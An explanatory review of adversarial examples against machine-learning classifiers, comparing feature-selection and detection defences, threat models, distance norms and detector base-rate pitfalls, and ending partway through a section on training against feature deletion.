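# Adversarial feature selection and the detection of adversarial inputs in deep learning

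## What are adversarial inputs, feature selection and detection?

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, a spammer might write "che@p" for "cheap" to get past a mail filter, or someone might change the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice so that an image classifier labels a car as a dog. Much of the literature calls such inputs adversarial examples.

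Feature selection and detection are two defences against adversarial inputs. Feature selection means keeping only some of the quantities available to a model, and a designer who expects an attack can take it into account when choosing which to keep. Detection adds a test that flags suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the model's output.

The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple computations, and research grew quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000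 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

### The smallest change that fools a model

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, describe the attack as an optimisation problem for a classifier that sorts samples into malicious and legitimate. Let x be the malicious sample that the attacker starts with, x′ the altered version, c(x′, x) the distance between them, and g the classifier's score, which is negative for samples it labels legitimate. The attacker's problem is:

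minimise c(x′, x) over x′, subject to g(x′) < 0

The attacker looks for the version of the sample nearest to the original among all those that pass as legitimate. For example, a toy spam filter adds 3 points if an email contains "cheap", 2 for "pills" and 1 for "winner", and then subtracts 4. An email with all three words scores 2, and the filter blocks it. Misspelling both "pills" and "winner" lowers the score to −1, and so does misspelling "cheap" alone. Misspelling "cheap" is the solution because it changes only one word.

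An attacker can tell from a linear filter's weights which features to change. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that the search is much harder for deep networks because the search space is non-linear and non-convex, so attackers settle for approximate solutions. Many methods for finding them use the gradient of the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the input back within the permitted distance of the original if it has moved too far.

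A second way to pose the problem is to fix that permitted distance as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and look for the most damaging input within it. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, find the least-distance version in Lowd and Meek's 2005 work and the fixed-budget version in a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues. Minimising the distance measures how much an attacker must change an input to fool a model. Fixing the budget gives the model's accuracy under attack and also underlies adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on inputs altered to maximise its loss within the budget.

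Both versions omit what makes the new label wrong. If an attacker alters a picture of a 3 until it really is a picture of an 8, the classifier should change its label. Wang and colleagues therefore add an "oracle" that supplies the correct label, such as a human annotator for photographs or, for a suspect PDF, a virtual machine that runs the file to check whether it is malicious. Under their definition, an altered input is adversarial if the classifier's label changes, the oracle's label stays the same, and the altered and original inputs are close together in the features the oracle uses. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still uses this definition for image classifiers. A small distance is only a proxy for an unchanged true label, as the PDF case shows. Researchers evolved variants of malicious PDFs until a learned classifier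 labelled them benign, and the changes were not necessarily minimal and did not need to be, as long as the files remained harmful.

### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose that an attacker raises the brightness of the first of four pixels by 3 and lowers that of the third by 4. The change is the vector z = (3, 0, −4, 0), and there are four common ways to measure its size:

- L0 counts the entries that are not zero, which gives 2.
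- L1 adds up the absolute values: 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest single change, which is 4.

L1 and L2 are cases of one formula, (Σ|zᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 and 2. L∞ is its limit as p grows, and L0 is a count that carries the same notation by convention. The choice matters, because the distances can disagree about which of two changes is smaller:

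| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The change to two pixels is smaller under L0 and L1, while the change spread over all four is smaller under L2 and L∞. An L∞ limit therefore lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas an L0 limit allows large changes to a few. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in an email, L0 is the Hamming distance, which is the number of words the spammer must add or remove. No distance has as clear a meaning for images. Serban and colleagues treat the right choice as an open question and mention the Wasserstein distance as one alternative. It measures how much pixel mass must move, and how far, to turn the original image into the altered one.

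### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. The smallest-change problem describes this kind of attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, so the model learns the wrong thing. For either kind, a claim that a defence works means little unless its designer specifies the attacker it faces, usually by goal, knowledge and capability.

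The attacker's goal may be an integrity violation (malicious inputs get through while the system otherwise works normally), an availability violation (legitimate users can no longer rely on the system) or a privacy violation (the attacker extracts information about the model, its data or its users). Evasion is usually an attack on integrity. Serban and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Biggio and Roli instead use "targeted" for an attack on a particular set of samples or a particular user.

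Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. A white-box attacker has all four. A grey-box attacker has some of them, typically the features and the kind of algorithm, and can collect similar data, train a substitute model and attack that instead. The altered inputs often fool the real target too. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, but this restriction protects the model less than it might seem to, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A black-box attacker also has some knowledge of the features. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone who attacks a malware detector must at least find out whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour when it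 runs. An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters too. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors which hold against fixed attacks may fail against adaptive ones, which are designed to take the detector into account.

Capability is what the attacker can alter, as distinct from what the attacker can observe. It is partly limited by the application. For example, a malware author can insert instructions that never run, but cannot delete the code that does the damage. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) points out that research often treats both knowledge and capability as either present or absent.

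Real attackers may use cruder methods than optimisation. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial inputs, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation. The smallest-change problem is best treated as a worst case. A defence that withstands the best possible attacker under a stated budget also withstands clumsier ones under the same budget, but an attacker who crops a picture may exceed that budget.

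### Features and how to select them

"Feature" has three senses in this literature, and authors move between them without notice.

The oldest meaning of "feature" is an input variable, such as one pixel or the presence of one word. In deep learning it more often means a hidden activation, a number that the network computes from the input in one of its inner layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the word in a similar sense. It models a classifier as a set of features with a weight for each, and training uses any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not the feature is robust. A robust feature still predicts the label after the attacker has made the worst change allowed. In work on detection, a feature may also be a statistic computed as input for a detector, such as the distance between a network's outputs on two versions of the same picture.

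Feature selection began as a way to choose a model's input variables. Designers use it to save computing time and memory, to help a model generalise from few training samples, and to make data easier to understand. Zhang and colleagues follow the standard division of its methods into filter, wrapper and embedded approaches.

A filter ranks features or subsets by some property of the data, such as the mutual information between a feature and the label (how much knowing one tells you about the other). It usually does this without the classifier that will use the features, so it needs little computation. A wrapper trains the classifier on a candidate subset, measures its performance, changes the subset and trains again. This directly optimises the performance the designer cares about, but 30 features have over a billion possible subsets, so in practice wrappers add or remove one feature at a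 time and may miss the best combination.

An embedded method selects during training itself. The textbook example is the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of linear regression. Given training inputs xᵢ with target values yᵢ, it chooses the weights w that solve

minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The left-hand term is the prediction error. The right-hand term is the L1 size of the weight vector, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how heavily it counts. This penalty drives some weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. When the features are uncorrelated and scaled to unit length, the LASSO takes the weight that ordinary regression would give each feature and moves it towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.5, weights of 2.0, 0.3 and −1.1 become 1.5, 0 and −0.6, so the middle feature is removed. A penalty on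 squared weights would have shrunk all three without removing any. Wang and colleagues therefore count L1 penalties in a classifier as an implicit form of feature selection.

In their standard form, none of these methods accounts for an attacker. They optimise accuracy, or a proxy for it, on data that nobody has tampered with. Adversarial feature selection, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, adds resistance to evasion to the criterion for choosing a subset of features. The adversary is a person trying to get a malicious sample past the classifier. The term is unrelated to generative adversarial networks and related methods, which train two networks in competition with each other.

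### Detectors and the base-rate problem

A detector is a rule or model that flags or rejects inputs as adversarial. It typically computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The response to an alarm depends on the application. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, suggest that an autonomous drone might return to base, and that the operator of an online service might identify and exclude the client who sent the input.

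At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it (ROC-AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

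Researchers like this number because it does not depend on the threshold, and *GraphRectify* (2026) makes it the primary metric for that reason. But an operator has to pick one threshold, usually one that produces few false alarms, and a good average over all thresholds can hide poor performance there. *NeuroTrace* (2026) therefore also reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

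Even these rates leave out something the operator needs to know, which is how many alarms are genuine. That share is the precision, a measure that *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports alongside the ROC-AUC, and it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs, and that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs:

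- 1,000 are attacks, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are clean, and the detector flags 49,950 of them.
- Of 50,900 alarms, 950 are genuine, or just under 2%.

When attacks are rare, nearly all the possible improvement in precision comes from reducing false alarms. Precision would still be about 2% if the detector caught every attack. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

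Axelsson made this argument for network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field had still not taken it into account. Most machine-learning detectors raised a false alarm on about one clean event in a hundred, and only a few got down to one in a thousand. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that more than half used some performance measures unsuited to the task. They also plot an artificial case with one attack per 100 clean samples. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks and flags 1% of the clean samples has an excellent ROC curve, but it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones.

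The same mistake is easy to make when evaluating adversarial-input detectors, because their test sets often contain as many attacks as clean inputs. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on 1,000 of each for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On such a set, 95% of the alarms from the detector in the worked example would be correct. Xu and colleagues reasoned that most real inputs are benign, so they set their threshold so that at most 5% of legitimate training samples exceeded it. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a 5% false-alarm rate is still far too high for anyone who must investigate each alarm.

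The attacker also partly controls the base rate. Someone who probes a model with hundreds of queries makes attacks much more common in that account than in overall traffic, so a detector that is useless on single inputs might still identify the account. This is one reason Xu and colleagues consider it useful to detect failed attempts.

### Room for the attacker

The idea that surplus features make a classifier vulnerable connects feature selection with detection. Suppose an oracle assigns the correct label using only one feature, x₁, and a second feature, x₂, rises and falls with it in the training data. A classifier with the score x₁ + x₂ may then be perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs. If both features of an input are 2, its score is 4. An attacker who lowers x₂ to −3 brings the score to −1 and flips the classifier's label, although the input is unchanged to the oracle. Wang and colleagues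 prove, under some continuity assumptions, that a classifier that uses all the oracle's features and even one more cannot be robust in their sense, however accurate it is. A classifier that uses exactly the oracle's features can be both robust and accurate.

The theorem is hard to apply, partly because nobody has a list of the features that people use to recognise a car. Unnecessary features can also be informative. In the example, x₂ predicts the label well on clean data, so a filter that ranks features by mutual information would rate it highly. Wang and colleagues also note that robustness alone is easy to achieve, since no change to the input can alter the output of a classifier that gives every input the same label.

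Still, the result suggests that a designer can either remove a feature the task does not need, which gives the attacker less to work with, or monitor it, expecting an attack to show up there. Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing combines parts of both approaches. It strips an image of detail that the task should not require, for example by reducing the number of colour levels, and runs the model on both the original and the stripped copy. The two predictions should roughly agree on a clean image. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model was relying on the discarded detail, and the detector rejects the input.

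## Does using fewer features make a classifier easier to fool?

Researchers disagree about whether a designer should keep as few features as possible, even if surplus features give an attacker more to manipulate. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argue that discarding features makes evasion easier, because an attacker can switch to something the classifier no longer uses. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, argue that a classifier with fewer features is harder to fool if the attacker's effort is measured relative to the number of features. In both papers a feature is an input variable. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much effort a change takes.

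### Swapping one word for another

Li and Vorobeychik start with a spammer's ideal email, the one the spammer would send if there were no filter. Every change makes it less useful to the spammer. The usual measure of this loss, which Lowd and Meek introduced in 2005, is the sum of the changes to all the features, each multiplied by that feature's importance to the attacker. If every word has an importance of 1, deleting "money" is a loss of 1 and replacing it with "cash" is a loss of 2, since one word disappears and another appears.

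Li and Vorobeychik object that the replacement hardly alters the message. They put interchangeable words into groups and count a swap within a group as no change, while deleting "money" still counts as one. A group may contain synonyms, or spellings that differ by a letter or two, such as "clearance" and "claerance". The same problem arises in detecting malicious scripts. On Unix, "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a detector that looks for only one of them is easy to evade.

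Swapping words for synonyms is more effective against a spam filter with a small dictionary. Suppose a filter adds 3 points for "money" and 2 for "cash". Replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by only 1. If the designer drops "cash" because it is redundant with "money" on clean data, the same swap lowers the score by 3.

To test the argument, Li and Vorobeychik used two collections of emails (Enron and Ling-spam) and a set of internet advertisements. They ranked the features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes, kept the top n and trained four types of classifier: naive Bayes, a neural network and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes by the widest possible margin. On the Enron emails, n ranged from 5 to 1,000. They then simulated attackers with a limited number of queries and a limit on the total amount of change. An attacker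 who found no way past the filter within these limits sent the email they had originally wanted to send.

Without an attacker, the error rate was typically lowest at an intermediate number of features. An attacker tended to shift this minimum to a larger number, so a designer who chooses the number of features using clean data will tend to choose too few. Larger groups of interchangeable words could make the increase in error larger. But the minimum also shifted under Lowd and Meek's cost function, which gives swaps no reduced weight, so substitution cannot fully explain the shift.

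Keeping more words is also a limited defence, because it helps only if the spammer's substitutes occur in the training data, and newly invented spellings do not.

### Training against the attacker's response

Li and Vorobeychik propose two remedies. The simpler one uses a single feature for each group of words, which records whether an email contains "money", "cash" or any other member. This also shortens the list of features, but an attacker gains nothing by swapping one member for another, because the feature stays the same. The method often did much better on Enron than two versions of an earlier game-theoretic defence. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error rate.

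The second remedy is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The designer chooses the weights w of a linear classifier, and each spammer then looks for the cheapest email that gets past it. Let xⱼ be the ideal email of spammer j, and F(xⱼ; w) the email that the spammer actually sends in response to w. The designer solves:

minimise α Σ ℓ(−w·xⱼ) over legitimate emails + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(xⱼ; w)) over spam + λ Σ |wᵢ|

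Here ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) is the hinge loss, which is zero for emails far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The constant α sets the relative importance of errors on legitimate emails and on spam. The last term is the same L1 penalty as in the LASSO.

F is difficult to handle because each spammer's response is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. Li and Vorobeychik rewrite the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record which altered email each spammer picks and whether the classifier lets it through.

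The full programme would need constraints for every spammer and every possible altered email, which makes it intractable, so they group the spammers into 100 clusters and represent each cluster by its average email. They start with a random set of attacks and solve for the classifier. They then compute the spammers' responses to it, add these to the set and solve again, repeating until no new attack appears. This method finds only a local optimum, but the resulting classifier significantly outperformed the ordinary classifiers and both versions of the earlier defence in every case they tested.

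When Li and Vorobeychik strengthened the simulated spammers by giving them more queries, the resulting classifiers had more non-zero weights, meaning they used more features. The L1 penalty selected these features during training, which answers a possible objection to their first experiment, that ranking words one by one is a crude way to choose them.

### Distance relative to the number of features

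Bao and colleagues object to how earlier researchers, including Zhang and colleagues in their work on wrapper-based selection, compared large and small models. Those comparisons used the total change an attacker must make. But changing 10 features out of 20 disturbs an input more than changing 20 out of 1,000, and a larger disturbance should be easier to notice. Bao and colleagues therefore divide the smallest successful change by a factor that depends on the number of features f:

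normalised distance = (smallest Lp change) / f^(1/p)

If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible Lp change to f features is f^(1/p), which occurs when every feature moves by 1. The normalised distance is the fraction of this maximum that the attacker needs. The divisor is f for L1, √f for L2 and 1 for L∞, so normalising has no effect on L∞ distances.

They also give a reason to expect smaller models to be safer. In a synthetic example, two classes differ in their first feature, and the second feature is noise. An SVM trained on both features, with ten points per class, fits the noise, which tilts its boundary away from the correct one. An SVM trained on the first feature alone learns a boundary much closer to the correct one. Adversarial inputs can exist in the gap between the learned and correct boundaries, and dropping the noisy feature narrows that gap.

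The tests used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an L1 penalty of varying strength to produce models of different sizes. There were three tasks:

- telling handwritten 7s from 9s in MNIST, with 784 pixels as features
- telling ransomware from harmless programs, with 232 features that count the calls a program makes to the operating system
- telling malicious PDFs from harmless ones, with 114 features that count keywords

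For each model, Bao and colleagues searched for the smallest successful attack under L1, L2 and L∞, assuming an attacker with full knowledge. They averaged the three normalised distances into a security score. On all three tasks, the score rose as the number of features fell, with some loss of accuracy.

| Task | Features kept | Security score relative to full model | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
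| MNIST | 100 of 784 | about 2 times | about 1.5% |
| MNIST | 10 of 784 | 5 times | about 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | 2 times | very little |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | about 3.5 times | about 6% |
| PDF malware | 10 of 114 | 0.7 times higher | 0.3% |

One of the MNIST results reported by Bao and colleagues is inconsistent. They report that the raw L1 distance was three times as high for the full model as for the one with 10 features. Normalising divides the first distance by 784 and the second by 10, which favours the small model by a factor of 78.4. Its normalised distance should therefore be 78.4 / 3, or about 26 times that of the full model, but they report 4 times, which would require the raw distances to differ by a factor of about 20. The L2 result does not have this problem, because the reported gain of 7 times is close to the factor of √78.4 ≈ 8.9 that normalising alone would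 produce. The small model has the larger normalised L1 distance either way, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and so is the size of the security score, which includes the L1 result.

The L∞ result is the best evidence for their conclusion. Without normalisation, the distance was 10 times as large with 10 features as with 784. For L1, the conclusion depends entirely on normalisation, since the raw distance was smaller with fewer features.

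The divisor comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), which uses it to compare attacks on images of different resolutions. If each pixel changes by about the same amount, the Lp size of the change grows as d^(1/p), where d is the number of pixels. Scaling the limit on the attacker's changes in the same way keeps the signal-to-noise ratio constant, so a person might find the change about equally hard to see in a small image and a large one. A spammer's effort doesn't scale this way, because rewriting 30 words takes about three times as much work as rewriting 10, however many words the filter uses.

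### The linear case

We can calculate exactly how the number of features affects a linear classifier's robustness to attack. Suppose the score is g(x) = w·x + b and the attacker wants to reduce a positive score to zero.

Under L1 the attacker pays for the total change, and the cheapest plan is to put all of it into the feature with the largest weight. Under L∞ only the largest single change counts. The attacker therefore moves every feature by the same amount t, and the score falls by t times the sum of the absolute weights. Under L2 the best plan is to change each feature in proportion to its weight. The smallest distances are:

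- L1: |g| / max |wᵢ|
- L2: |g| / √(Σ wᵢ²)
- L∞: |g| / Σ |wᵢ|

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for small changes to a neural network's input, using the gradient of the loss instead of the weights.

If an input has a score of 1 and the classifier has d features with equal weights of 1/d, the L1, L2 and L∞ distances to the decision boundary are d, √d and 1. Spreading the weight over more features means an L1 attack must make a larger total change to the input, because no single feature has much influence, but it makes no difference to an L∞ attack. Dividing each distance by d^(1/p) gives 1 in all three cases, so normalising cancels the effect of the number of features, including the added protection against L1 attacks.

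An irrelevant feature, by contrast, can make a classifier easier to fool. Suppose a classifier has one useful feature of weight 1 and a score of 1, and noise in the training data gives an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.5. If the irrelevant feature is 0 in the input under attack, the score is still 1, but the L∞ distance falls from 1 to 1/1.5, or 0.67, because the attacker can now change both features at once. The table shows each distance, with the normalised distance in brackets.

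| Weights | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| ten of 0.1 | 10 (1) | 3.16 (1) | 1 (1) |
| a hundred of 0.01 | 100 (1) | 10 (1) | 1 (1) |
| one of 1, one of 0.5 | 1 (0.5) | 0.89 (0.63) | 0.67 (0.67) |

The last row also shows how normalising can mislead. An L1 attacker would ignore the irrelevant feature because the useful one has a larger weight, so the L1 distance needed to fool the classifier stays at 1. But the normalised distance halves, which wrongly suggests that the attack has become easier.

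The equal-weight case assumes that weights shrink as 1/d, but in neural networks they usually start out larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation gives weights of about 1/√d. The sum of the absolute weights then grows as √d and the L∞ distance shrinks as 1/√d, so a picture with four times as many pixels needs half the change per pixel. They prove that vulnerability grows this way in most common architectures before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more strongly.

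The formulas also imply that the largest weight should be small against an L1 attacker, which favours many even weights. Against an L∞ attacker, the sum of the weights should be small, which favours setting many of them to zero. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, draw the same conclusion from a theorem in robust optimisation. Under mild conditions, training an SVM against worst-case changes of limited L1 size to the data is equivalent to penalising the largest weight. If the L∞ size is limited instead, the training is equivalent to using the L1 penalty that performs feature selection.

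Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam with 200 word features and on PDF malware with 114 keyword features. They assumed attackers want to change as few features as possible. The attacker could add or remove words in the spam test, but could only add keywords in the PDF test, since removing one may break the file. They measured the detection rate at low false positive rates as the attacker changed more features. The SVM that penalised its largest weight was hardest to evade on both tasks, although this penalty sets no weights to zero. Combining it with an L1 penalty gave a much sparser classifier that was still reasonably secure.

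Sparsity can help against an attacker who can change every feature, but only slightly (an L∞ attack). In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) made the input sparse before passing it to a linear classifier. They report that this protects against L∞ attacks, both in theory and on MNIST.

### Whether attacks on small models stand out more

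Bao and colleagues also argue that smaller models make attacks easier to detect. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance statisticians use to test whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average on one set and its average on the other, over all functions in a chosen class.

In practice one estimates its square with a kernel K, a function that measures how similar two samples are. For samples x from one set and z from the other:

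MMD² ≈ (average K within the first set) + (average K within the second set) − 2 × (average K between the sets)

If the sets come from the same distribution, samples are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. Bao and colleagues use K(x, z) = x·z / (‖x‖₁ ‖z‖₁), where ‖x‖₁ is the L1 norm of x. For non-negative features, this is equivalent to dividing each sample by the sum of its features, averaging each set, and taking the squared Euclidean distance between the two averages. It therefore can't detect differences between the sets that leave these averages unchanged.

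On MNIST, the estimate between adversarial inputs and clean training data was 10 to 100 times the estimate between clean test data and clean training data, for every number of features. The estimate for adversarial inputs rose steeply as the number of features fell. Bao and colleagues conclude that attacks on smaller models are exponentially easier to detect.

But the estimate for clean data rose at roughly the same rate, so the ratio between the two stayed about the same. A detector has to distinguish attacks from ordinary variation in clean data, so a wider gap helps little if that variation has grown in proportion.

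The kernel itself causes part of the rise. Suppose that two features make up 60% and 40% of the total in clean inputs, and 50% each in adversarial ones. The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If each feature is replaced with ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the original share, the squared distance falls to 20 × 0.01² = 0.002, although the inputs contain the same information. Going from 20 features back to 2 would multiply the estimate by ten without making any attack easier to detect. The experiment does show that the attacks differed from clean data at every model size, which is useful for building MMD-based detectors, but it is weak evidence that discarding features improves those detectors.

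### Features that cost the attacker nothing

So far, a change to any feature has counted toward the size of an attack. Wang and colleagues, who prove that one unnecessary feature can destroy a classifier's robustness, measure distance only in the features that the oracle uses. Changing only other features, by any amount, therefore leaves the distance at zero.

In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5, the attacker can bring the score to zero by lowering the irrelevant feature by 2 and leaving the useful one unchanged. Wang and colleagues give the example of a spammer who adds words in a font too small for people to see. A filter that counts those words relies on something the reader never uses. Wang and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why researchers could evade two PDF malware classifiers with every malicious file they tried. Both classifiers relied on features, such as the presence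 of a long comment section, that have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious.

An unnecessary feature does not always make a classifier vulnerable to attack, though the theorem can be read as saying that it does. The proof assumes that two inputs far apart in the classifier's features must receive different labels, which does not follow from the continuity assumption. A classifier may give a feature no weight, or the feature may have a limited range. If the irrelevant feature in the example can only lie between 0 and 1, changing it lowers the score by at most 0.5, so an input with a score of 1 keeps its label. An unnecessary feature is dangerous when an attacker can, with little effort, change it enough to outweigh the useful ones.

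This is compatible with Li and Vorobeychik's result. Invisible words don't matter to the person reading the email, so a designer loses nothing by ignoring them. "Cash" matters to the reader as much as "money" does, and is redundant only statistically, because the two words carry similar information about the label.

Bao and colleagues address this point by distinguishing between choosing how to represent the data and selecting features from that representation. They accept that a spammer can get past a filter by writing "prof1t" for "profit" if nobody designed the filter to handle it. But they expect the features that selection removes to be of little use to an attacker if the original representation was reasonable. Their experiments do not test this, because the attacks never swap a feature the model uses for an equivalent one that selection removed.

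### Standard selection methods on malware data

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, examined how standard ways of reducing the number of features affect robustness. Their data consisted of more than 11,000 malware samples in 16 classes, with over 260 features. They compared four methods:

- principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations of them
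- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much performance drops
- recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly trains a model and removes the least important features
- mutual information with the label, calculated for each feature separately

They applied each method to five types of classifier: SVMs, decision trees, random forests, neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Two of the attacks altered the training data. The third added the same number to every feature of the test inputs, which they chose to do the most damage on average across the classifiers.

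None of the four methods helped in every case. All four reduced the SVM's loss of accuracy under every attack, but none did so consistently for random forests. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, principal component analysis made the attack on test inputs considerably more damaging. Permutation importance and mutual information gave the most consistent improvements.

The "mitigation score" behind these results is the accuracy lost to an attack before feature reduction minus the accuracy lost after it. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% before feature reduction and from 70% to 50% after it. The score is +10 points, even though the reduced classifier is less accurate both with and without the attack. Meymani and Razavi-Far note that the score measures relative improvement, not absolute performance.

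The attack on test inputs is also much weaker than the ones Bao and colleagues used. It adds the same amount, t, to every feature, which changes a linear score by t times the sum of the weights, so positive and negative weights cancel. An attacker who can choose a direction for each feature can change the score by t times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 1 and −1, the first attack does nothing and the second changes the score by 2t. Meymani and Razavi-Far leave other evasion attacks to future work. Their study is good evidence that the effect of feature reduction varies with the classifier, but it does not show how reduced models perform against an optimised attack.

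### Which answer holds for which attacker

The answer depends on how hard a change is for the attacker and on which features the designer drops. The linear formulas give the smallest successful change in two cases. In the first, a classifier splits its weight equally between two copies of a useful feature, which the attacker must change separately. The designer then drops one copy and gives the other the full weight of 1. In the second, the designer drops the irrelevant feature of weight 0.5.

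| What the attacker pays for | Dropping a duplicate | Dropping an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Total change (L1) | 2 → 1, easier to fool | 1 → 1, no difference |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 1.41 → 1, easier to fool | 0.89 → 1, harder to fool |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 1 → 1, no difference | 0.67 → 1, harder to fool |

Li and Vorobeychik's answer therefore holds for spammers and other attackers whose effort grows with each feature they change, as long as the discarded features carried useful information. It holds even more strongly if the attacker can swap equivalent features without extra effort, in which case the designer should merge those features instead of dropping some. Bao and colleagues' answer holds for an attacker who can change every feature slightly, such as by adding faint noise to a whole image. It holds for an L1 attacker only if effort should be measured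 relative to the number of features, for instance because a larger relative change is more likely to be noticed.

If an attacker can change some features freely, the designer should drop those features, even when they predict the label well on clean data. Malware writers can often change features freely only by adding content to a file. Bao and colleagues suggest removing only features that indicate harmless behaviour. If every remaining weight in a linear classifier counts towards "malicious", adding content can never lower the score. The classifier then has less evidence that a file is harmless, so it may raise more false alarms.

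## How can features be chosen with an attacker in mind?

The best features depend on the attacker, so a designer can model the attacker when choosing them. Some researchers simulate attacks while they train a classifier or select its features. Others look for features that an attacker cannot exploit. A feature here is again an input variable, such as a word in an email or a keyword in a PDF.

### Training for the worst deletion

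An early method keeps every feature but trains the classifier to work when some are missing. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, set up a game between a designer, who picks the weights w of a linear classifier, and an adversary, who deletes K features from each input by setting them to zero. The deletions can also represent losses that no attacker causes, such as when camera pixels fail or when a word like "hurricane", which may identify spam in the training data, is missing from later spam.

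For an input x with label y (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate), feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ towards the correct answer. The worst deletion removes the K largest contributions. If s is their sum, the loss for that input is:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

This is the ordinary hinge loss with s added. Training minimises its total over all inputs, together with a penalty on large weights.

The toy spam filter adds 3 points for "cheap", 2 for "pills" and 1 for "winner", then subtracts 4, so an email with all three words scores 2. With K = 1, the adversary deletes "cheap", and the loss is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. A filter that adds 2 points for each word and subtracts 4 also gives this email a score of 2, but the worst deletion removes only 2 points, so the loss is 1. Training therefore tends to avoid relying heavily on any one feature.

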